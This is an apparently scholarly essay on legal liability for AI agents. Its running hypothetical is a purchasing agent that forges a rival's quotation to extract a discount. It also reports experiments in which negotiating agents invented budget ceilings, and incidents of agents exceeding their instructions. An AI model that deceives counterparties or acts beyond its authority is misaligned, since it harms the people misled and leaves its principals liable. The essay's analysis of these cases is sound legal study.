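The forgery does well on the first three factors, but only autonomy and persistence have much to do with intent. Being hard to understand does not make a system more purposeful, and a chatbot does not act with more purpose when it talks to children than when it talks to accountants. Opacity is a good reason to ease the burden of proof, and a vulnerable user is a good reason to demand more care, but these are reasons for wanting somebody held liable. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors justify attribution without establishing intent in any deeper sense, and that one system may count as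 acting intentionally in tort but not in criminal law. This suggests that "intent" is a misleading name for what their factors measure.

### The broken server and the software licence

Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments to test whether AI agents behave in ways that courts usually treat as evidence of intent. In one, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the test environment removed software the agent needed, denied permission to use files, created conflicts over network ports and corrupted the configuration partway through. The experiment had 50 trials, with the order and severity of the failures randomised.

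The agent never changed its objective, even in trials where it gave up. It almost never just repeated a failed command. Instead it changed its approach, sometimes even switching programming languages. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred at once than when the failures were mild. Gervais and Nay think small repairs were hopeless in those trials, so the agent had to start again with a new design. Some of the trials that counted as failures still produced complete code, which the damaged environment could not run.

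In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. One had instructions to minimise cost, maximise flexibility and get access to the source code. The other had to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a negotiating playbook. All 100 sessions ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the exchanges allowed, and the agents settled on terms that were not in their instructions. They also consistently misled each other, opening with extreme positions and claiming budget ceilings and cost constraints that did not exist, although nothing in the prompts told them to.

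If, as the negotiation results suggest, inventing a budget ceiling is ordinary behaviour for an agent that has a price to beat, Pryce and Ostler will find it harder to call the forged quotation unforeseeable. Gervais and Nay describe such misrepresentation as a predictable by-product of letting agents optimise. Andon Labs's finding that a leading model made up competitors' quotes supports that view.

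The experiments are weak support for the conclusions drawn from them. They include no human comparison, so they cannot show whether agents bluff more or less than human buyers, who often invent budget ceilings. Each experiment used a single kind of task. The agent never changed its goal in 50 trials, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level that is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 per cent, and nobody tested whether the agent would abandon the server if it had a good reason to. Gervais and Nay give no rate for successful trials or for bluffs. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation, with minimal human steering. They offer this as a further illustration of autonomy, but it also means that an AI system made the first judgment about whether AI agents had kept to their goals.

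### Looking through the system to the people

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, treat a system's conduct as evidence about the people behind it. They worry that the system's autonomy shields those people from liability. In their example, a user asks an AI system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches a swarm of smaller bots that copy vast amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots, the user gave only a general and lawful instruction, and the developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool. They see a similar pattern in the case of an Uber test car that hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the safety driver instead.

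Their remedy is a legal fiction they call permeable. Making an AI system a legal person would be an opaque fiction, because blame could stop at the machine. Under a permeable one, a court examines the system's operation as if it were an agent, but only to identify the human choices behind it. They compare this with older fictions, including the Roman rules that let slaves do business without being legal persons. A master was fully liable for a deal he had ordered, and otherwise liable only up to the value of the fund he had given the slave to manage.

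The court would use observable features of the system as proxies, with goal-directedness standing in for intent, predictive processing (the system's anticipation of what will happen) for foresight, and safety architecture for the standard of care. It would then draw a graph of the causal links among the people, companies and AI systems involved, and use it to divide culpability among whoever developed, adapted, deployed and used the system. The system's goals are a clue to the goals of the people who trained it, because they shaped its goals by rewarding some behaviour and not other behaviour.

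The clue is better evidence of the ends people intended than of the means. If a court applied this framework to the forged quotation, it could trace the agent's plain pursuit of a lower price to Hatch, who wanted one and was entitled to. It could not trace the lie to anyone, since neither Hatch nor anyone at Ostler asked for lies or is known to have rewarded them. The evidence on intent therefore tends to clear the humans. The other two stand-ins count more heavily against Ostler. An agent that can predict how a supplier will react to a rival's offer can also exploit the prediction, and Ostler should have known what its product could do. There was no approval step for outgoing email and no block on writing in another firm's name. That evidence supports a claim of carelessness, which Garside could have brought without the framework, although the framework would help a court to organise the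 evidence.

### Could the agent itself qualify?

If conduct is enough for intent, it is fair to ask why the agent should not qualify as a wrongdoer in its own right. The philosopher Christian List goes part of the way. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he argues that anything has free will if it meets three conditions:

- it acts towards goals on the basis of states like beliefs and desires (intentional agency);
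- it has more than one course of action open to it (alternative possibilities);
- those states make the difference to what it does (causal control).

None of these requires consciousness, so List's free will is much easier to come by than the autonomy Véliz has in mind.

List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether people need to see it as a choosing agent to explain it well. A thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer only figuratively, because the mechanical account is simpler and just as good. He thinks the same of a chess computer. Human beings are different, since nobody could explain an election by describing neurons. Pryce's agent seems closer to the voter than to the thermostat. We can explain its switch from asking to forging by saying that it wanted a lower price and asking had not worked, but not by listing the calculations inside the model. List doesn't think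 it matters that the software may be deterministic at the lowest level, because he thinks alternatives exist at the level of description that includes agents.

However, List thinks free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Responsibility also requires moral cognition, which other animals largely lack even though great apes plausibly have free will in his sense. So the agent might pass his test for free will and still not be a wrongdoer.

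*Guilty Robots?* (Simmler and Markwalder, 2018) argues that robots could one day become persons in criminal law. It rejects the view that a defendant's guilt depends on facts about her inner freedom, since nobody can prove scientifically that any human being could have acted otherwise. Courts attribute that freedom to people because society does, and the paper argues that personhood in criminal law is attributed in the same way. Gless and colleagues had argued that only someone who can take part in an argument about a rule can call the rule into question by breaking it. Simmler and Markwalder reply that whether breaking a rule calls it into question depends on how other people regard the rule-breaker.

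Simmler and Markwalder's test is how people react when something disappoints them. If a bridge collapses, people learn from it and stop trusting bridges of that design. If a neighbour steals, people may trust him less, but they also insist that he should not have done it, and punishment reinforces that judgment. A robot would be a candidate for guilt once people reacted to it as they do to the neighbour, which Simmler and Markwalder say has not happened yet. They reject the objection that a robot cannot feel its punishment, because they think punishment works mainly as a symbol.

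Garside's likely reaction to the forgery supports Simmler and Markwalder's theory about the present, since its sales manager would probably be indignant with Pryce and merely wary of the software. The theory is less comfortable as a guide to the future. If guilt follows from how people regard a machine, a manufacturer could bring a machine closer to guilt by giving it a more appealing manner, like that of the robots in their opening examples, Nao, whose shoulders droop when it is "sad", and Pepper, which is "afraid" of the dark. Simmler and Markwalder insist that attributing guilt is not arbitrary, because it has to serve criminal law's function of keeping people's confidence in its rules. That explains when a society will convict robots, but it does not show that convicting them would be right.

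### Purpose or obedience?

One objection to the server experiment is that the agent was told to build a server, so its continued attempts to build one could show either purpose or mere obedience to a prompt. Sticking to a goal may not be enough to show purpose, since a thermostat does that too.

List considers a version of this objection from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks machines that act only when a person starts them are best seen as junior partners in a collaboration that humans initiate and supervise. List replies that a system may exercise agency while it is active and lie dormant in between, like a hibernating animal. He adds that some systems, such as a drone that watches a coastline, could take the initiative during long tasks.

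List's reply seems right, and in any case an agent can act on purpose while obeying. A hired thief steals on purpose, though somebody else chose what to steal. Deceit depends on the lie, which was a means, and Hatch supplied only the end. The server experiment measured loyalty to an end, so it provides very little evidence about cases like Garside's. The negotiation experiment provides more, because the agents chose to mislead when their instructions left the tactics to them.

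Even there, a false statement is not always a lie. Language models also make things up when they have nothing to gain, and a fabricated budget ceiling or quotation could be that kind of error. List's condition of causal control suggests a way to tell the difference. Under this condition, an intention caused an action if the agent would not have acted that way without the intention, and would have acted that way with it in other similar circumstances. Ostler could use its log to run a test that nobody could run on Hatch, recreating the episode in three versions where Garside grants the discount at once, the price no longer matters, or a genuine cheaper quotation is available. If the forgeries appear only when deception would help, purpose is the better explanation, but if they appear regardless, the agent has a defect that happened to be profitable.

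### A fiction that hides a choice

A deeper objection is that inferring intent from conduct disguises a decision about who should be liable. Jaap Hage accepts something close to this. According to Brożek and Jakubiec (2017), in *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines*, he holds that people ascribe intention and free will to one another rather than discover them. He draws the radical conclusion that a machine's lack of "real" intentions cannot bar it from responsibility, because humans do not have them in that sense either. The remaining question is whether holding machines responsible would have good consequences, such as improving how they or others behave. Hage (2016), in *Should Autonomous Agents Be Liable for What They Do?*, cautiously answers that it sometimes would, depending on the circumstances.

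Brożek and Jakubiec agree that people ascribe intentions, but they deny that legislators can ascribe them wherever it is useful. People have to be able to understand the law, and they understand conduct through folk psychology, the everyday vocabulary of beliefs, wants and intentions. To show what happens without it, they imagine a governing party of strict materialists that rewrites the criminal code so that guilt depends on raised blood pressure in certain parts of the brain instead of intention, recklessness or negligence. Nobody could live by such a law, even if the science were perfect.

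Brożek and Jakubiec then imagine Mr Y, a likeable and helpful man who turns out to be an android running clever algorithms. They think most people would stop feeling grateful to him or blaming him, and would see him as more like a car than a person. A statute that made machines responsible would therefore remain law in books and never become law in action. They allow that this could change as people's concepts change.

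Mr Y is an illustration, not evidence of what people would actually think of him. That would take experiments, and Brożek and Jakubiec wrote before millions of people talked to machines every day. Their argument is against holding the machine itself responsible. It is much weaker against Gervais and Nay, who want to hold a human or a company responsible. Brożek and Jakubiec accept that companies can be liable because there is always some person behind a company's acts. They doubt that an autonomous machine's acts trace back to a person in the same way. The forgery partly supports this doubt, because Hatch wanted cheap oak but was not the source of the lie.

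Inferring intent can also hide a choice about who should bear a risk. Suppose a judge reasons that the agent intended to deceive, that it was acting for Pryce, and that Pryce therefore deceived Garside. Each step sounds like a finding of fact, but together they make an honest firm liable for fraud. That result may be defensible, since employers already answer for lies their employees tell at work, but the judge would owe Pryce an argument for putting the risk on it. Calling the wrong intentional also matters because intentional wrongs can bring punitive damages and a reputation for dishonesty, while careless ones usually lead only to compensation. Gervais and Nay would say that the law has always used such fictions and that their factors let courts adjust the fiction to each doctrine. A statute making firms pay for their AI agents' false statements would reach the same result with less reliance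 on a fiction.

### Whose lie was it?

The evidence in the log supports saying that the agent forged the quotation in order to deceive Garside, provided that "in order to" describes only how its conduct was organised. The one real use of this description in court is to stop Pryce and Ostler from passing the email off as a random glitch and to direct attention to why a system built to pursue savings had so few safeguards against deception.

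Inferring intent from the system's conduct does not by itself get Garside its £40,000. Gervais and Nay believe existing agency law would, because under American rules a principal answers for misrepresentations by an agent with apparent authority. Mukherjee and Chang point out that those rules define agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and software is not a person and cannot consent. English vicarious liability has the same gap. A court could extend the rules by analogy, and there is a decent case for doing so, but it would be making new law. Otherwise, Garside would still have to prove that Pryce or Ostler was careless.

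The agent's functional intent also does not make any human a criminal, and Hatch did not know about the forgery. Gervais and Nay treat the persistence of agents as evidence about the people who deploy them, particularly about whether they knew the risk they were creating. They argue that published evidence of how agents behave makes it harder to deny the awareness that recklessness requires, and that deliberately choosing not to test can also count against a firm. Ostler did test and found nothing, but it now has the log. If it keeps selling the agent unchanged, the next supplier to receive a forged quotation will be able to point to people who knew this could happen.

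## The case for liability that follows autonomy and control

A court could decide who pays Garside its £40,000 without finding intent in anyone, human or machine. It would need to know what the agent could do without approval and who could have restrained it. Someone who agrees with Véliz and Bryson that machines are not fit to be blamed can still hold this view, because it assigns responsibility to people around the machine.

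### Wrongdoing without a mind

An early philosophical version comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They argue for a "mind-less morality", in which an agent can do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. To count as an agent, something needs three properties:

- interactivity, which means that it changes state in response to a stimulus;
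- autonomy, which means that it can change state without one;
- adaptability, which means that it can change the rules by which it changes state.

Whether something has these properties depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Someone who reads only the emails between Pryce and Garside sees an agent that was refused twice and then tried something new. An engineer who traces the calculations inside the model sees outputs following from inputs and may find no autonomy. Floridi and Sanders accept this, and hold that the question of whether something is an agent has no answer until someone has chosen the level.

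Morality then works as a threshold on the chosen features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For example, Ostler could set a threshold requiring every rival price its purchasing agent mentions to come from a document a supplier really sent, and check the log against it. The forged quotation fails this check whether or not the agent understands honesty.

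"Evil" is a strong word for failing a check, and Véliz would probably say that "dangerous" is enough. The theory is more useful for separating the judgment that an agent did wrong from the question of who is responsible. A court that thought this way could say that the system did something wrong and then look for someone else to hold responsible. Floridi and Sanders treat animals and organisations the same way, and they admit the drawback that this makes the class of moral agents much larger. But their theory has no rule for choosing between Pryce and Ostler.

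### Risky agents

Ayres and Balkin (2024), two Yale law professors, offer such a rule in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They start from a loophole in defamation, copyright and criminal law, which often make liability depend on intent. If AI programs intend nothing, a person could escape liability by having a program do what she would otherwise do herself.

Ayres and Balkin would close the loophole with two methods that courts already use on people and companies. The first is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The second is to apply an objective standard, comparing conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what anyone had in mind. Under either method, a person or a human-run company is responsible, because Ayres and Balkin regard the program as a technology that some people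 use and that affects others.

They see three ways for that responsibility to arise. A principal is responsible for what an agent does on its behalf, which would make Pryce liable. A principal is also responsible for careless training or supervision, which could make both Pryce and Ostler liable. And whoever hosts a program for others to use must make it reasonably safe, which would make Ostler liable. Their example is a language model that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not research stories. They would ask whether its designers chose training material carefully, filtered harmful output, tested thoroughly and kept updating it. A warning label would not excuse a poor design. People who publish what the model wrote would have to take reasonable steps to check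 it first.

Ayres and Balkin also hold that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. English law currently gives Pryce that advantage, since the firm would probably have been liable if Hatch had told the lie. Their two methods would remove the advantage to different degrees. If a court ascribed the agent's presumed intention to Pryce, the firm would be liable even if it had supervised the agent perfectly, whereas under a standard of reasonableness it would be liable only if it had been careless. Ayres and Balkin do not say which method fits deceit, but their principle about substitution supports the first, because careful supervision would not have saved Pryce from liability for an employee's lie.

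Ayres and Balkin's proposal is much harder to accept in criminal law. They explain why the law sometimes requires proof of a person's actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required such proof because people who fear a mistaken conviction censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself. That is true of the program, but the defendant would be a person. Where a crime requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose, they would instead hold those who design, maintain and implement the AI system to a standard of reasonableness. Hatch might then commit fraud by being careless, although the Model Penal Code rarely makes mere negligence a crime. They give no reason why she should lose that protection by using software. The proposal does not have this problem as a rule about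 compensation.

### Excuse or aggravation

The agent's autonomy can help or hurt Pryce and Ostler. It helps them if they use it as an excuse, arguing from Matthias's responsibility gap that the more the agent did by itself, the less control they had.

An AI agent's unpredictability hurts its deployer's defense if the complaint is that the deployer released something it could not direct. A driver who knows his brakes are unreliable cannot defend himself by saying they failed on their own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. A defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, and companies have published enough incidents of agents exceeding their instructions for deployers to know that it happens. The paper therefore argues that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a deployer cannot use it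 to claim the harm was unforeseeable.

The argument depends on how broadly a court defines the "kind" of harm. If the kind is "agents do things nobody authorised", almost everything an agent might do is foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement hardly protects anyone. If it is "agents deceive suppliers to get a better price", the harm was foreseeable only if Ostler had some specific warning of such deception. Incidents of agents deleting files would not count as that warning, but Andon Labs's report would, provided it came out before the forgery.

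A court may soon have to consider lack of control as an aggravating factor on a much larger scale. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after incidents that included the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If that allegation succeeds, OpenAI's lack of control over what its agents did will be part of the case against it.

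### What California ruled out

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bill was a precaution. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), no defendant was known to have won with this argument, and the main example of anyone trying it was Air Canada's failed attempt to blame its chatbot.

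Two industry groups, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted the aim but feared that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The enacted text addresses this by preserving every other defence, so a defendant may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". One of the bill's supporters noted with some regret that claimants still have to prove everything they did before.

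If Pryce and Ostler were in California, Ostler could not argue that the agent acted alone. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a forgery, which is largely the same defense, and that Pryce chose to let emails go out unapproved. So the law changes less than its wording suggests. But Ostler could not settle the dispute by blaming the agent, and the dispute would move to foreseeability, where the agent's independence may count against Ostler. A jury would probably also have to divide the entire loss among Hatch, Pryce and Ostler, because an AI system is not a person and is unlikely to qualify as an entity.

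The statute covers civil claims only. In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic member of the Kentucky House, proposed a criminal counterpart. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that the proposal would confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability. It has not reached a vote, and Kentucky's legislature next meets in regular session in January 2027. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes its target as people who use AI to carry out criminal conduct. Hatch did not do that, and a law that stops her from blaming the agent does not change the fact that she lacked a guilty mind.

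### Rules that follow control

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than California and changes who is legally responsible. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment is controlling it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The definition does not depend on the car's inner workings.

Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives and faces penalties if it drives badly. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, she commits no offence by the way the car is driven, but she keeps other duties, such as insuring it. Her immunity ends if the car has asked her to take over and given her enough time to do so. Under an earlier statute from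 2018, the insurer pays people whom the car injures while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government says it aims to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires human control but does not settle who bears the loss when that control fails. Companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and the oversight must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid over-relying on it, override it and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties would not apply to Pryce's agent even in the EU, because buying timber is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

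Compensation in the EU comes partly from the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether or not it is part of a physical object, and claimants do not have to prove fault. As Blycha and colleagues note, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer also remains liable for later defects that arise from something still within its control, such as a software update or the failure to supply a safety update. Matthias worried that makers would no longer be responsible for machines that learn, and the directive ties their responsibility to continuing control.

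It would not help Garside, even if Garside were in the EU, because Garside is a company that agreed to a bad price. Only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damage to property that is not purely for business use, or loss of personal data.

A New Jersey bill, A5607, is the strictest of these rules and depends least on autonomy. Its sponsors introduced it on 5 October 2026, and an Assembly committee approved it two weeks later by five votes to one, with one abstention. In mid-November it still needed approval from the Appropriations Committee, both chambers and the governor. The bill would give chatbot providers a duty to ensure that use of the chatbot does not injure a user, and they could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). It covers customer-service and general-purpose chatbots,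 and applies to the businesses that distribute them as well as the developers. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 per violation for failing to prevent specified harms, but it gives a defence to companies that made reasonable efforts.

A5607 fits Bryson's view that whoever puts a system to work should answer for it. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage firms from using agents unless they can manage and insure the exposure. Garside's problem is again whether it can claim, because the bill protects users and Garside only received the agent's email.

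### What £200 would have bought

Garside therefore has to prove ordinary carelessness. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. English judges weigh the same things without multiplying them.

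Suppose Pryce's agent sends 300 emails a year, Hatch needs two minutes to read and approve each one, and her time costs £20 an hour. An approval step would then cost £200 a year. Suppose also that without this step there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a forgery that costs a supplier £40,000, and that Hatch would catch it. The step would remove an expected loss of 0.02 × £40,000, or £800 a year, which is four times its cost. On these invented numbers, leaving it out was careless.

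| Change to the assumptions | Yearly cost of approval | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | £200 | £800 |
| The yearly chance of a forgery is 0.5 per cent | £200 | £200 |
| Hatch spots only one forgery in five | £200 | £160 |
| The agent sends 20,000 emails a year, with the same yearly risk | £13,300 | £800 |

The parties would disagree most about the 2 per cent. Ostler's clean testing record would not refute it, because even 150 simulated years of buying without one forgery would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of almost 2 per cent a year. The last row shows why a busy firm may reasonably decline to have a person approve every message, although more emails would probably also mean more risk. But that does not justify doing nothing, since the firm could have a person check only the emails that quote a competitor's price.

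Without liability, Pryce also has no financial reason to spend the £200 on the approval step. The £40,000 that Garside lost went to Pryce as cheaper oak, so the step would cost Pryce £200 plus, on average, £800 in lost discounts. A court in a negligence case looks at the claimant's loss, so *L* is the full £40,000, although an economist might argue for a smaller *L* because the forgery transferred money without destroying any.

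Autonomy affects the formula in two ways. An agent that chooses its own methods is more likely to cause unexpected harm, which makes precautions more worthwhile. But autonomy may also make precautions more burdensome, since a person who has to check every step loses most of the time the agent was supposed to save. Greater autonomy therefore does not always mean a greater duty to supervise. Past some point, the careful choice may be to use a less capable agent or none, and Ayres and Balkin say the law should regulate, among other things, the decision to use AI at all.

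### Is autonomy a fact?

All of this assumes that judges can tell an autonomous system from an automatic one. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, doubt that any such property separates the two. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, and that it varies with the observer and the setting. They regard talk of models with "increasing agency" as nonsensical, and point out that it is convenient for companies, because a company that persuades the public that its model is an agent can shift blame to the model.

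The European Parliament's record gives this argument some support. In February 2017 it asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, a "specific legal status" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as electronic persons responsible for damage they cause. Experts objected that the idea overestimated the machines' abilities and was too influenced by science fiction. In October 2020 the Parliament decided that no such status was necessary, because the activities of AI systems are nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. AI had become more capable in the meantime, but the Parliament had changed how it described AI systems and, with that, who it thought should be responsible.

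Courts have done something similar with Google's search engine. In a 2009 English defamation case, a judge held that Google had not published the offending search results, because the work had "all been done by the web-crawling 'robots'". An Australian judge later held that Google did intend to publish what its automated systems produced, since its staff had designed them to do that. The cases differed in other ways, including whether Google had received a complaint, but the first judge treated the automation as a reason to excuse the company and the second treated it as a reason to implicate it.

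This is a serious problem for any rule that treats autonomy as a trait of the machine, and especially for the excuse, which requires the machine to have been the real author of the act. It is less serious for rules about control, which depend on arrangements people make. Pryce configured the agent to send email without approval, and that is true whether an observer calls the agent an independent actor or ordinary software. The Automated Vehicles Act uses the word "autonomously" but defines it by whether anyone is monitoring the car. SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of driving automation most lawyers cite, avoids the word because even the most advanced driving systems do not govern themselves.

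The Parliament's 2020 resolution also contained a draft regulation under which operators could not escape liability by arguing that an autonomous process had caused the harm. California enacted much the same rule five years later. The EU draft never became law, and the Commission later withdrew its own proposal for a directive on AI liability. But the draft shows that legislators can reject this argument without first agreeing on what autonomy is. They still need some way to measure degrees of control if liability is to vary with it.

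### The nearest human

The other objection is that rules based on control tend to place responsibility on the person closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the people who built it, despite having had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but a light on their control panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, when the valve was actually open.

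The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a similar medical case. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to three of their deaths. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so failed to notice when it was set to overdose a patient. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims about reliability, and concluded that it was hard to blame any one person.

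Sometimes the nearest human does deserve part of the blame. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators named that as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually gets things right. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

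The £200 approval step could do the same to Hatch. Suppose Pryce had adopted it, and the forged quotation reached Hatch as the 187th email of the year, with a convincing letterhead and a plausible price. She has two minutes, and could discover the forgery only by ringing the rival sawmill, which nobody has told her to do. She clicks "approve". The log now lists her by name as the person who authorised the lie, and Pryce and Ostler can both blame her.

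Under English law, if a court decided that Hatch had been careless, Pryce would be vicariously liable for her, which it cannot be for the agent. Oddly, Garside might well find it easier to recover its money than if no human had been involved. But that would require a finding of fault against the person who had the least power to prevent the forgery, and Pryce might discipline her for it.

Legislators can limit this without abandoning control as the test. The Automated Vehicles Act gives the user-in-charge immunity for driving she is not doing and moves responsibility to a company that can change the software. The AI Act takes a less direct approach, requiring that overseers have the competence and authority to intervene. Both reflect the fact that a person can be present, even with a stop button, without being able to predict or correct what the machine does. A court could apply the same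 reasoning to Hatch by asking how many messages she had to approve, how long she had for each, what she could see, and who set those conditions.

In the case of Pryce and Ostler, if Hatch would catch only one forgery in five, her approval is not worth £200 a year. Suppose instead that Ostler could stop the agent from sending any quotation that had not arrived from a real supplier, for £5,000 a year spread across 500 customers. Each customer's share would be £10, against an expected loss of £800, and only Ostler could have built the safeguard.

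## The case for making AI systems legal entities

Ostler could have built that safeguard for almost nothing, so a court that assigned responsibility by control would probably hold Ostler liable. This approach works only if the party in control was careless and can pay. If Ostler had gone bankrupt and Pryce had taken every reasonable precaution, Garside would have nobody to sue. Some lawyers and AI researchers would let Garside sue the agent itself, or a company that the agent runs, and collect from money held in the agent's or company's name. The court would not have to decide whether the agent has a mind, just as it does not ask whether a limited company has one.

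### Three debates about personhood

Legal personhood is the status of holding legal rights or duties in one's own name. People who debate it for AI are often arguing about different questions. *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2019) distinguishes three contexts. The *ultimate-value* context concerns whether an AI system matters for its own sake and so deserves legal protection. The *responsibility* context concerns whether courts can hold it liable for harm. The *commercial* context concerns whether it can own property and make contracts.

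Véliz's claim that algorithms feel nothing matters in the ultimate-value context, because a system that cannot suffer needs little protection. It matters much less for liability or commerce, since companies own buildings and pay damages without feeling anything. A legislature could therefore let Garside sue the agent without giving the agent a right not to be switched off.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, separates protection from liability in a similar way, by comparing a river with a ship. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, partly to recognise the duties that local Māori owe it as an ancestor. Maritime courts treat a ship as a defendant so that people it has harmed can collect compensation. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a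 community can take apart and reassemble. One combination it suggests is "sanctionability without suffrage", in which an AI system could be sanctioned but could not vote.

The two purposes are harder to separate in practice, because an entity needs property to pay a judgment, and owning property is a right. Salib and Goldstein (2026) would give AI systems such rights for the sake of human safety. Using game theory, they argue that under present law people and AI systems are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does. Rights to make contracts, own property and sue would give both sides something to lose from a fight. Although this argument is about human interests, the rights would also protect AI systems. A legislature that wanted only to make AI systems liable could therefore end up giving them rights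 as well.

### Arresting the ship

Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is no responsible person to find. Maritime law met a similar difficulty, because ships can do enormous damage while their owners sit abroad or behind a web of shell companies. Its solution is the action *in rem*, a lawsuit against a thing:

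1. Someone with a claim against a ship asks a court to arrest the ship.
2. The owner can come to court, defend the ship and satisfy the claim.
3. If the owner stays away, the court can sell the ship or its cargo and pay the claimant from the proceeds.

Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship without anyone believing that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software.

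Seizing an agent's money is more promising than seizing the agent itself. A ship is in one harbour at a time and can be sold, but someone could copy an agent to another country before the court order arrived. An arrested copy of Pryce's purchasing agent would also fetch nothing, since Ostler sells the same software to anyone. The analogy with ships therefore depends on a fund that belongs to the agent and that a court can reach, like the fund a Roman slave managed. Garside would gain nothing by suing an agent with an empty account.

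Leibo and colleagues call their approach pragmatic because they ask which obligations it would be useful to attach to which AI systems, rather than what those systems really are. They treat personhood as something communities confer rather than discover. This answers the objection that the agent has no mind, but they still have to show that personhood would be useful. If a court can easily reach a solvent owner, making the agent a defendant may not be useful.

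### The A-corp

Before a court can seize an agent's money, it has to know which agent caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib imagine someone who lets an AI agent improve her home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI comes to her home because her network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

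They think the law needs two kinds of identity for AI systems. "Thin" identity ties each act of an AI system to a human being. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the unit that caused the harm. They illustrate the need for thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame for everything Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, no punishment will deter Betty.

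Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The human owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the manager could pass limited permissions on to other AI systems. An act would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate. Every valid act would therefore be traceable to an identifiable owner, which would solve the problem of thin identity.

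Thick identity is supposed to emerge from competition over resources. Any agent with a goal needs money and computing power to pursue it, and in an A-corp these belong to the company. A manager that gives an agent with different goals access to these resources may lose them. A-corps whose managers choose agents badly run out of money, and over time those that survive have agents that work toward shared goals. Those agents would then have a reason to avoid paying damages.

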